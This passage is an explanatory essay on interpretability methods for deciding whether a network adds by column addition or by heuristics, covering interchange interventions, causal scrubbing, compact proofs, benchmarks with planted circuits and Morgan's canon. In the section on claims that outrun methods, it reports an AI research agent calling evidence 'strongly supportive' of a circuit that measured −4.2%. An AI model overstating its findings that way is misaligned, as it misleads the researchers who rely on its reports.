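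That guarantee holds only if the true account is on the list. If every candidate fails, the researcher at least learns that the true account was missing. A worse failure occurs when the network bypasses a unit that every candidate relies on, because the program can then finish normally and issue a false guarantee. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these false guarantees, so it is worth adding some tests chosen without regard to the candidates.

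### A dropped carry or a bad estimate

Column addition and the method that joins an exact last digit to a rough estimate both add two-digit numbers correctly when they work properly, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart by their answers has to look at how they fail. Column addition can drop a carry. The other method can start from an estimate that is too far off and give a wrong answer with the right last digit. The table shows the results for two sums that both equal 95.

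| | 36 + 59 | 41 + 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Column addition with the carry dropped | 85 | no carry to drop |
| Last digit joined to an estimate of 88 | 85 | 85 |
| Last digit joined to an estimate of 101 | 105 | 105 |

A model that answers 85 to 36 + 59 may have dropped the carry or made a low estimate. An answer of 105 counts against a dropped carry, which can only make the total 10 too low. An answer of 85 to 41 + 54 also counts against it, because that sum has no carry. If a model's errors on sums like 36 + 59 are all 10 too low, that is only weak evidence of dropped carries, because its estimates may tend to run low. (Haiku's estimate for 95 was about 92.) Low estimates would also produce errors on 41 + 54, so that sum is the better test.

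Column addition can also go wrong by adding a carry that isn't due. This would give 105 for 41 + 54, but it still could not give 85 for that sum or 105 for 36 + 59. Larger numbers provide another test. Dropping the carry from the tens column in 457 + 268 gives 625 instead of 725, while an estimate accurate to one per cent would not be off by 100. An error in the last digit doesn't distinguish the two methods, because both use the same one-digit sums to find that digit.

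This test is easy to run. Llama 3.1 8B got about 200 (2%) of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 wrong. The units column produces a carry in 4,500 of them. If every error came from dropping that carry, all 200 errors would be among those 4,500 sums. If carries made no difference, about 110 errors would be among the other 5,500, or somewhat fewer if the model makes more mistakes on large totals.

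### Rare and extreme inputs

When a system makes few mistakes, a tester has to look for inputs that one of the methods would probably get wrong. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) discusses a one-layer transformer that got about 99% of five-digit sums right. It failed on sums such as 77,778 + 22,222, where a carry from the units sets off a carry in all four remaining columns. It could pass a carry across two columns but not across three or more. A carry runs through all five columns in only a few sums per hundred thousand, so a random test of 10,000 sums would probably include none.

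Quirke and colleagues then trained a two-layer network with extra examples of these rare sums, and it reached 99.9999% accuracy. Their first two hypotheses about its algorithm failed their tests. In the account that passed, the network sorts the columns into three cases. Digits that add up to 10 or more always produce a carry, those that add up to 8 or less never do, and those that add up to 9 do only if a carry arrives from the right. The network combines these cases before it writes the first digit of the answer, which a person using column addition would write last.

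A system may also fail on a strange input for reasons unrelated to its algorithm, such as an unfamiliar number format. The tester can check for this with an input that looks just as strange but that the suspected method should handle. For 77,778 + 22,222, a good match is 77,777 + 22,222, where nothing carries. The tester can also change the conditions instead of the input, as Aguado and López-Moliner did when they altered gravity to separate prediction from optical acceleration cancellation. If the system passes, that shows only that it can handle the kinds of difficulty the tester thought of, as KataGo's developers discovered with ring attacks.

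### Response time and depth

Psychologists can also use response times. A person who adds in columns should take longer over 36 + 59 than over 41 + 54 because of the carry, while a person who joins a last digit to an estimate should take about the same time over both. The totals need to match because sums with carries tend to involve larger digits, which might slow people down whatever method they use. Response times are little help with a language model that answers in a single token, since every forward pass runs through the same layers. A model that reasons in writing produces more text for some problems, but it may have learned in training to write more about those kinds of problem.

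The fixed number of layers is evidence about which algorithm a network uses, as it was with the Othello network. In ordinary column addition each carry depends on the previous one, so a network that worked through the columns in turn would run out of layers if the numbers were long enough. A network could instead merge two neighbouring columns into a block that carries, doesn't carry, or carries only if a carry arrives from the right. Merging blocks in pairs deals with eight columns in three rounds and sixteen in four. A fairly shallow network could therefore handle long carries by a general method, though not the one that children learn.

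A small network's failure doesn't prove that it has too few layers. Quirke and colleagues found that two layers with three attention heads each was the smallest design that reached the accuracy they wanted. One layer may be unable to do the task, or training may have failed to find a one-layer solution that exists. The number of layers also limits only what a model can compute in a single pass, and a model can get around that limit by writing out its carries.

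### Swapping an intermediate quantity

A researcher can use an interchange intervention to test the steps between input and output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records the activity at the place thought to hold 4 + 5. The researcher then runs it on 1, 2 and 3, but swaps in the recorded activity at that place. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 9 + 3, or 12.

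If such predictions hold for every pair of inputs and every quantity in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that changing a quantity in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network. Geiger (2025) extended the theory to cover activation patching, circuit analysis and several other methods.

Researchers need to choose inputs as carefully here as in a behavioural test. Suppose the network adds the last two numbers first, and the researcher mistakes the place that stores their sum for one that stores the sum of the first two. The swap would then produce 1 + 11, which is also 12. If the recorded run used 7, 5 and 4 instead, the two orders would give different results, 15 and 10. Requiring the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs catches this mistake, but a researcher who samples a few convenient pairs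 could miss it.

The same kind of swap can distinguish the two ways of adding two numbers. Column addition has a carry, so replacing the carry in 36 + 59 with the one from 41 + 54, which is zero, should give 85. The estimate method has no carry, but it has a rough size. If a researcher takes the size from 24 + 24 and inserts it into 30 + 61, the answer should be the number nearest 48 that ends in 1, which is 51. The closest equivalent in column addition is to insert the tens digit of 48, which gives 41.

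Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks trained to judge how two complicated sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The correct answers come from comparing matching phrases and combining the results step by step in a tree. BERT got 88% of a hard test set right, and the swaps showed that it partly followed this structure. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no sign of the structure.

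A failed swap is harder to interpret. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong places may miss existing structure. This may have happened when Dalton tried to change a carry inside Olmo. A successful swap also means little if the researcher used an unrestricted map to find the quantity, since such a map can match almost any algorithm.

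A network may also use both methods at once, as the two-node circuit in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does. The candidates should therefore include combinations of methods, which are easy to overlook when asking whether a model uses an algorithm or a heuristic.

### Replacing everything that shouldn't matter

In an interchange intervention, the researcher changes a quantity and checks that the output changes as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes the opposite test, in which the researcher replaces all the activity that could be replaced without harm if the hypothesis were true, and checks that the network still performs as well as before.

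One hypothesis might be that a model adds by joining a last digit to a rough size. While the model adds 36 + 59, a researcher can replace its last-digit activity with that from 12 + 13, whose answer also ends in 5, and its size activity with that from 41 + 52, whose answer is about as large. Activity that plays no part in the hypothesis can come from any sum. The researcher makes all these replacements together and applies the same rule to the earlier parts that feed into each quantity. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer 95. The researcher then repeats the test with many sums, and accuracy should fall if the model relies on anything the hypothesis leaves out.

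Taking the replacement values from other inputs keeps their normal spread and removes only their connection to the current input. Researchers at Redwood Research used the method to refine their account of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. They proposed that two attention heads check that the sequence begins with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and that a third checks that no bracket closes before its partner has opened.

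A vague hypothesis passes causal scrubbing easily, because if it allows everything to matter, the researcher has nothing to replace. Scrubbing also tests only which inputs a part treats alike, not what value the part holds, and Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't rule out every false hypothesis.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports another problem, found by testing the method on artificial examples with known mechanisms. Scrubbing accepted the true hypotheses, but it also accepted some false ones because their effects cancelled out. For example, if the replacements spoil 50 right answers and correct 50 wrong ones, average accuracy stays the same. A commenter on the post suggested searching for the most damaging replacements that the hypothesis allows, instead of choosing them at random. One of the post's authors thought this would prevent the failures in their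 main examples.

### Shorter proofs

Knowing how a system works can make it much easier to prove that it is correct. There are 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to twenty digits, far too many to check. But if an adding machine treats every column the same way, it is enough to check every pair of digits with and without an incoming carry, which is 200 cases.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, grade explanations of neural networks by using them to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. The proof has to assume that anything unexplained lowers accuracy as much as it could. A correct and detailed explanation should therefore allow a short proof of a high minimum accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this method can assess any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers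 arrived at it.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copied whatever received the most. The researchers compared 102 ways of proving how accurate the networks were. Three of them show the pattern:

| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved, on average |
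|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the network divides into parts | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on a number's size | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is so much shorter because attention produces a weighted average. If the network gives correct answers for certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also give correct answers for mixtures of them, so the proof doesn't need to check the mixtures. The third proof replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations. Among proofs that treat attention as depending only on a number's size, the proved accuracy tended to be higher for networks where that was closer to true. This is good evidence that the proved accuracy partly measures how well the explanation fits.

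Small errors make the method hard to extend to large networks. Attention multiplies four matrices together. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the errors were small, but for the proof they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Depth makes this worse. If each of 50 steps could enlarge an error by 10%, a proof would have to allow for an error 117 times the original size, even if the real errors mostly cancelled. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel, and suggest reasoning about typical errors instead of the worst ones.

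A low figure alone therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. But it can help researchers decide where to look for parts that don't fit, as it did with Wu and colleagues' card-shuffling networks.

### Predicting answers to new inputs

An explanation should also help predict what a network will do with inputs that nobody has tried. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. On the training data, a network could succeed by checking either that the brackets were properly nested or just that there were as many opening as closing brackets. The two rules disagree about sequences such as ")(", which the networks never saw in training.

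Using only sequences like those in training, the researchers looked for attention heads that tracked the points in a sequence where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% went on to reject most of the badly nested sequences. Of all the networks that rejected most of these sequences, 68% had such a head. None of the one-layer networks had such a head or learned the nesting rule.

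The researchers tested the prediction on networks they had set aside, measuring how often it ranked a network that followed the nesting rule above one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions from the heads scored 0.85, while predictions from the number of layers and the training settings scored 0.95. When the combination of settings was also new, the heads scored 0.73 and the layers and settings scored 0.54. The heads therefore carried information about an unfamiliar kind of network, but far from enough to rely on.

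Some of these heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule but didn't help it do so. When the researchers made the networks spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of head followed the nesting rule less, and networks with another type followed it more. The same change lowered accuracy on ordinary sequences by only 0.6% on average, so a test on those sequences alone would have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Another 18 networks used neither expected rule on the new sequences and just looked at the first bracket, so a test that considers only two candidate rules can miss the one a network uses.

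Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. Earlier work had found where the model represents the results of comparing the price with the limits. The researchers recorded the activity there as the model processed a new question, inserted it into questions the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as they should. If they did, the researchers predicted that the model would get the new question right.

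When the new questions used a different currency, this method scored 0.86 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, while the model's own confidence scored at most 0.63. It did best on eight of ten kinds of changed input and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The advantage was smaller when researchers knew only part of the mechanism. For example, it scored 0.81 on multiple-choice questions with a distracting passage added, compared with 0.77 for confidence.

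This is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than a prediction from a symptom would be, because Huang and colleagues chose activity that had already been shown to affect the answers. But they predicted only whether an answer would be right. Predicting *which* wrong answer a model will give, such as 105 for 36 + 59, would be more informative about its algorithm. Work on harder tasks is also at an early stage. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), two simple methods predicted with 58% and 69% accuracy whether a model that answered an olympiad problem correctly would still be correct after the problem was changed. Guessing gives 50%.

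### What an outside evaluator can run

Anyone who can send a model questions can compare its errors with those that rival algorithms would make, and can search for rare inputs on which one of those algorithms should fail. If the service also reports token probabilities, the evaluator can see which wrong answers the model nearly gave, which helps when it makes few mistakes. An argument from depth requires knowing how many layers the model has. Interchange interventions, causal scrubbing and the prediction method of Huang and colleagues all require reading and changing the model's activity during a forward pass. In practice this means having the weights or getting the developer to run the experiment. A compact proof requires the weights themselves.

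An outsider can still run causal experiments on the prompt. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds odd behaviour, changes one detail of the prompt at a time, and samples 30 responses to each version. In one case, a model seemed to make a coding error because of misleading parameter names, so renaming the parameters should have prevented it. These experiments show which parts of the prompt affect the response, but not how the model uses them.

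Reading a model's internal activity is not always more informative than reading its transcript. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change another model's behaviour. Claude always had the transcript, and in some runs it could also use one of three tools that describe the other model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their descriptions usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated whether one had led to the other. The researchers note that most of the behaviour was simpler than what they normally investigate with such tools. The tools could also only read activity, whereas the swaps that could distinguish a carry from a rough estimate require changing it.

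## How often is the attributed algorithm wrong, and in which direction?

No survey or replication study in interpretability or AI evaluation appears to count how often researchers credited a system with the wrong algorithm. Other sciences have large projects that repeat published studies and record how many findings hold up. Part of the problem in AI is that checks go unrecorded. In *Where are the AI safety replications*, one researcher describes repeating an experiment on a model's bad behaviour with some of the training examples removed, getting the same result, and mentioning it only in a Twitter comment.

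### Claims that outrun their methods

The closest thing to an error count measures how claims are worded, not whether the attributed algorithm is wrong. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the strength of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with what their methods can establish. By its standard, neither a probe nor patching justifies saying that a component "encodes" a concept, or that a set of components is "the circuit" for a task, and 53.5% of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The average was 64% for papers that looked for circuits and 35% for applied papers.

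Joshi and colleagues rightly warn against treating this as an error rate. One paper they used to calibrate the scheme spoke of "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, which the scheme counts as too strong, yet several groups had independently replicated the paper's findings. The count is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding with some human checking, and when seven language models repeated the work from fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. Finally, the count doesn't show the direction of error, because "the model uses heuristics" and "the model uses trigonometry" would count as equally strong claims, and a claim weaker than its evidence scores zero.

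Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for sections stating the assumptions that would make a causal claim valid, such as the assumption that patching does not activate a dormant pathway. They found none in ten hand-picked papers and report none in another thirty. But the two people who coded the thirty saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they had little chance of finding such a section. The assumptions may also hold in papers that don't state them.

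*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) comes closer to checking conclusions, because it describes an automated system that re-runs the experiments. In one case, an AI research agent had studied how a model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names, and concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the circuit it proposed, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2%. In another project, on unanswerable questions, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. Anyone who compares the numbers with the conclusions can see these errors. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes another automated check, in which a language model reads an account of a circuit and looks for the standard kinds of evidence. This could catch a missing test, but not a wrong algorithm that had passed all the usual tests.

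### Networks with a known answer

To measure how often a method goes wrong, researchers need networks whose algorithm they already know. Tracr, a tool that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so they know which program it runs. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that such a transformer looks very unlike a trained network, since most of its weights and activity are zero and its features never overlap. A method that does well on it could therefore still do badly on an ordinary trained network.

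Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 transformers that look more natural but contain known circuits, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. They first chose which part of the network should hold each step of the program. During training they swapped that part's activity between two inputs, made the same swap in the program, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed. A network meant to compute 3x + 2 could still give perfect answers and pass every one of these swaps while parts outside the circuit supplied some of the result, so they also swapped activity in those other parts and penalised any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until each passed all the swaps of both kinds on a separate set of inputs.

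For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a similar network for the task with two names and had each method rank the network's connections by importance. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. Guessing should score about 0.5, and a random ranking scored 0.44. The best method scored 0.81, so it would rank about one in five of these pairs in the wrong order.

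Patching every connection directly scored only 0.28 at finding the planted circuit, which is worse than chance. On GPT-2 Small, the same method had produced the circuits that came closest to reproducing the model's behaviour on this task, so those results would have been a poor reason to choose it here. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effect.

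The other half of MIB tests whether methods can find an intermediate quantity that the model is sometimes only assumed to compute. For two-digit addition, that quantity is the carry. A method scores well if swapping the activity it picks out changes the answer as column addition predicts. The best score was 65% in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma-2 2B, and Mueller and colleagues regard the Gemma results as no better than chance. For multiple-choice questions, the best scores for the position of the right answer were between 91% and 100%. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants in a competition later that year improved on several other quantities, but the best score for Llama's carry stayed at 65%.

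Mueller and colleagues say that these models may contain no carry. That now seems quite likely for Llama, given later evidence that it adds using remainders and rough size. If so, the benchmark incorrectly penalized methods for failing to find a carry.

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which opened in July 2026, instead labels models by their behaviour. Štefánik and colleagues write the solution to each olympiad problem as a small program, so they can change the numbers in the problem and calculate the new answer. If a model solves the original but fails most of the altered versions, they label it brittle on that problem. Entrants must predict the label, and may use the model's internal activity. The scores of the two baseline methods had margins of error of about 8 and 10 points, so the weaker one, at 58%, may be little better than guessing. Even a perfect entry would not identify the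 model's algorithm, because many different general methods could make a model robust.

These figures don't measure how likely a claim about a large language model is to be wrong. The networks with planted circuits are small and do one task each, and they were trained so that nothing outside the circuit affects the output. A language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks and may compute the same answer in several ways. The scores also measure only whether a method finds the right parts, and researchers can still misdescribe what those parts do, as they did with the card-shuffling networks. Finally, people chose the programs in these networks, so the benchmarks can't show how often ordinary training produces a heuristic.

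### Ten corrections

The cases where a later account replaced or revised an earlier one may also show a direction of error. Some of the earlier accounts below are published claims, and others are what an observer would naturally assume.

| System | First account | Later account | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fielders | Work out where the ball will land | Steer by the ball's angle | Towards a heuristic |
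| Fielders, since 2025 | Steer by the angle alone | Also use an expectation about gravity | Away from a heuristic |
| Dragonflies | Hold prey at a constant angle | Predict how their own turns shift its image | Away from a heuristic |
| Networks judging sentence pairs | Compare meanings | Match words | Towards a heuristic |
| Othello network | Updates the board move by move | Applies many local rules at once | Towards a heuristic |
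| Taxi network trained on random walks | Has an incoherent map | Has a good map that fades on long trips | Away from a heuristic |
| Small networks, modular addition | Multiply positions on a circle | Mostly average them, then double the angle | Between general methods |
| Small networks, card shuffles | Multiply matrices | Rearrange a small set of points | Between general methods |
| Llama 3, adding | Uses many separate rules | Combines remainders with a rough size | Away from a heuristic |
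| Claude 3.5 Haiku, adding | Carries the one | Joins a last digit to an estimate | Towards a heuristic |

In the table, four corrections go in each direction, and two replace one general method with another. Both mistakes happen, but these counts don't show how common each one is. Someone else could count the fielders as one case, add the Go programs and get a different balance. Some of the later accounts are also disputed. Researchers have more reason to write up a surprising explanation than an expected one, and the table leaves out models that worked just as everyone assumed.

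Most of what large models do has no accepted explanation, so nobody can say whether the usual guess about it is right. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. That seems too harsh, given how much researchers have learned just about how models do arithmetic. But Barez and colleagues, who are far more sympathetic to the field, agree that methods for explaining models have lagged behind what the models can do.

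For both fielders and Llama's addition, the first correction in the table replaced the textbook method with a simple rule, and the next partly reversed that change. This pattern may be more than an accident of which cases were selected. A simple rule is easy to state and makes a memorable finding, while a mixture of methods takes longer to establish. Perhaps people should expect such mixtures more often than they do.

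### What training favours

Even without an average rate, an observer can consider the amount of training data, since more data makes a general method more likely. Vikrant Varma and colleagues argued in 2023 that grokking depends on how large the network's weights must be for each method. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while a general method needs weights of the same size however many examples it covers. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours the general method once there are enough examples. Below that number it favours memorising, which is why a network can "ungrok", or return to memorising, if its training continues on a small enough set.

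The training examples also have to include enough cases where a simpler rule fails. Training on a million sums does not push a network to learn to handle long chains of carries if none of the sums contains one, and the adding network that learned to handle them had seen extra examples of them. Similarly, too few sentence pairs in MNLI broke the word-overlap rule for training to push networks away from it.

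Long training helps if something continues to discourage the clumsier solution. Beckmann and Queloz note that a network's internal complexity usually falls when it groks, as though it had replaced memorised examples with something more compact. It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, because the small networks were trained on the same few thousand examples repeatedly, while a language model is trained on much of its text only once or a few times.

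A bigger network has more room both to learn a general mechanism and to memorise. Trott found that in larger Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token developed earlier in training, and the strongest of these heads were more sharply focused. This is only modest evidence that size helps, because the heads are a very simple component and Trott measured what they attend to, not what they do. In modular addition, extra width pushed networks from one general method towards another.

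A transformer's depth can rule out the algorithm an observer would use. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied machines that have a fixed number of states and read symbols one at a time. A light switch is one such machine, and the task is to work out from a list of presses and pauses whether a light that was off at the start is on at the end. The obvious method updates the light's state after each symbol, so 1,000 symbols take 1,000 steps. A transformer with a dozen layers can't do that in one forward pass, but it could count all the presses at once and check whether the total is odd.

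Counting works for a switch, but another method works for every machine of this kind. Each symbol acts as a rule for turning one state into another. A network can combine neighbouring rules in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 symbols take ten rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can reproduce any such machine exactly on T symbols with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of T, and that for many machines a fixed number of layers is enough.

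They also found that ordinary training produces these shortcuts, and that the trained versions are brittle on inputs unlike those in training. An observer could easily misjudge such a network in either direction. Its method may be exact over the whole range for which it has enough layers, even though it doesn't follow the steps a person would. But the version that training found may be a poor copy of the exact one.

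Some sceptics think a language model is only a bag of heuristics. As Beckmann and Queloz describe this view, models rely on word statistics or, at best, on a broad collection of shallow correlations. A defender of the view can always say that an apparently general circuit is just a larger bag of heuristics. One reply is that complexity falls during grokking, whereas adding more heuristics should increase it. Another is that calling a model a bag of heuristics is informative only when it predicts gaps between the rules where the model will fail, and a complete set of rules for addition modulo 5 has no gaps. The sceptics' case is stronger for large models than for small ones, because the cleanest general circuits come from networks trained extensively on a single task.

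### Morgan's canon and the opposite bias

When the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, people use rules about which to prefer. The best known is from the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, who wrote in 1894 that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him discover this by accident and gradually get quicker at it, but a visitor might have thought the dog understood latches. Morgan later added that the rule allows a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

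Critics ask why overrating an animal should be worse than underrating it. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick argued in 2008 for dropping Morgan's canon and refusing any explanation, high or low, that goes beyond the evidence. Elliott Sober, another philosopher, pointed out that simplicity can favor the higher explanation, because if two closely related species behave alike, one shared mechanism may be a simpler hypothesis than two different ones.

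It is also hard to say which faculty is lower, and harder still for networks. Looking up a sum in a table of a million is a cruder step than column addition, but training has to build far more to produce the table. Someone who prefers the table because it is "only lookup" has chosen the less parsimonious explanation.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner described a related bias he called anthropofabulation, in which people compare an animal or machine with an exaggerated picture of what humans do. They assume that humans use insight or a general rule, find that the animal or machine uses something simpler, and conclude that it lacks the ability, without checking whether humans use something simpler too. Buckner raised the point about animals in 2013 and later extended it to neural networks. It also applies to the work on defining concepts and on grid puzzles, since neither study gave people the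 same test as the models. People's own accounts of how they do a task can't replace that test, as the catchers' mistaken theories showed.

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish two ways of underrating a model. The first is to treat every failure as a missing ability. A model may do badly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical and still reliably give the grammatical version a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so it may be failing because of how it was asked rather than because of the grammar. The second, mechanistic chauvinism, is to discount a model's success because its method is unlike ours. A demonstrated failure on new inputs is evidence that a method is narrow, and critics of language models can often point to such failures, but a difference from the human method is not evidence of narrowness.

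Fitzpatrick's rule seems the best guide to what to believe, but how to act can still depend on the consequences of each mistake. An engineer about to rely on an untested network has good reason to assume, when planning, that it uses a heuristic. Someone judging whether a system could do harm should worry more about underestimating it.

### When "only a heuristic" is a fair verdict

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that the idealised algorithm often wouldn't have done better, contrary to what the word "only" implies. One of his examples is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, you go through the clues in order of reliability (is it a capital, does it have a major football team?) and stop at the first one that separates the two cities. In 1999, Gigerenzer and colleagues compared this rule with multiple regression, which weighs and adds up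 all the clues, on 20 real problems. Regression fitted the original data slightly better, at 77% to 75%, but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases, at 71% to 68%.

The explanation lies in how prediction errors add up:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is a method's average error across many samples of data, and variance is how much its answers change from sample to sample. A method that estimates many weights from little data has low bias but higher variance, because it picks up accidents of the sample. A rule that ignores most of the information has more bias but much less variance. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel and colleagues found the same thing in investing, where none of 14 optimising methods consistently beat splitting the money equally. They estimated that, with 25 assets, the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat an equal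 split.

Paula Parpart and colleagues showed in 2018 that simple rules like take-the-best are extreme cases of methods that use all the clues but trust the data less. In their tests, methods between these extremes and the full calculation usually performed best, so ignoring information is not an advantage in itself. A heuristic should therefore be compared with a sensible version of the full calculation, and against that its advantage shrinks or disappears.

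This defence of heuristics applies better to fielders than to machines that add. Wind, drag and blurred vision can all spoil a fielder's prediction, so "only a heuristic" is an odd criticism of a fielder who catches the ball. Adding 36 and 59 involves no such noise, and column addition is exact, so no heuristic can be more accurate, though one may need fewer layers. The criticism is therefore fair for a network that adds correctly up to some size but fails on larger numbers, if anyone expected it to handle them. It is also fair for the X-ray network that relied on background noise, because a better cue was available in the same image.
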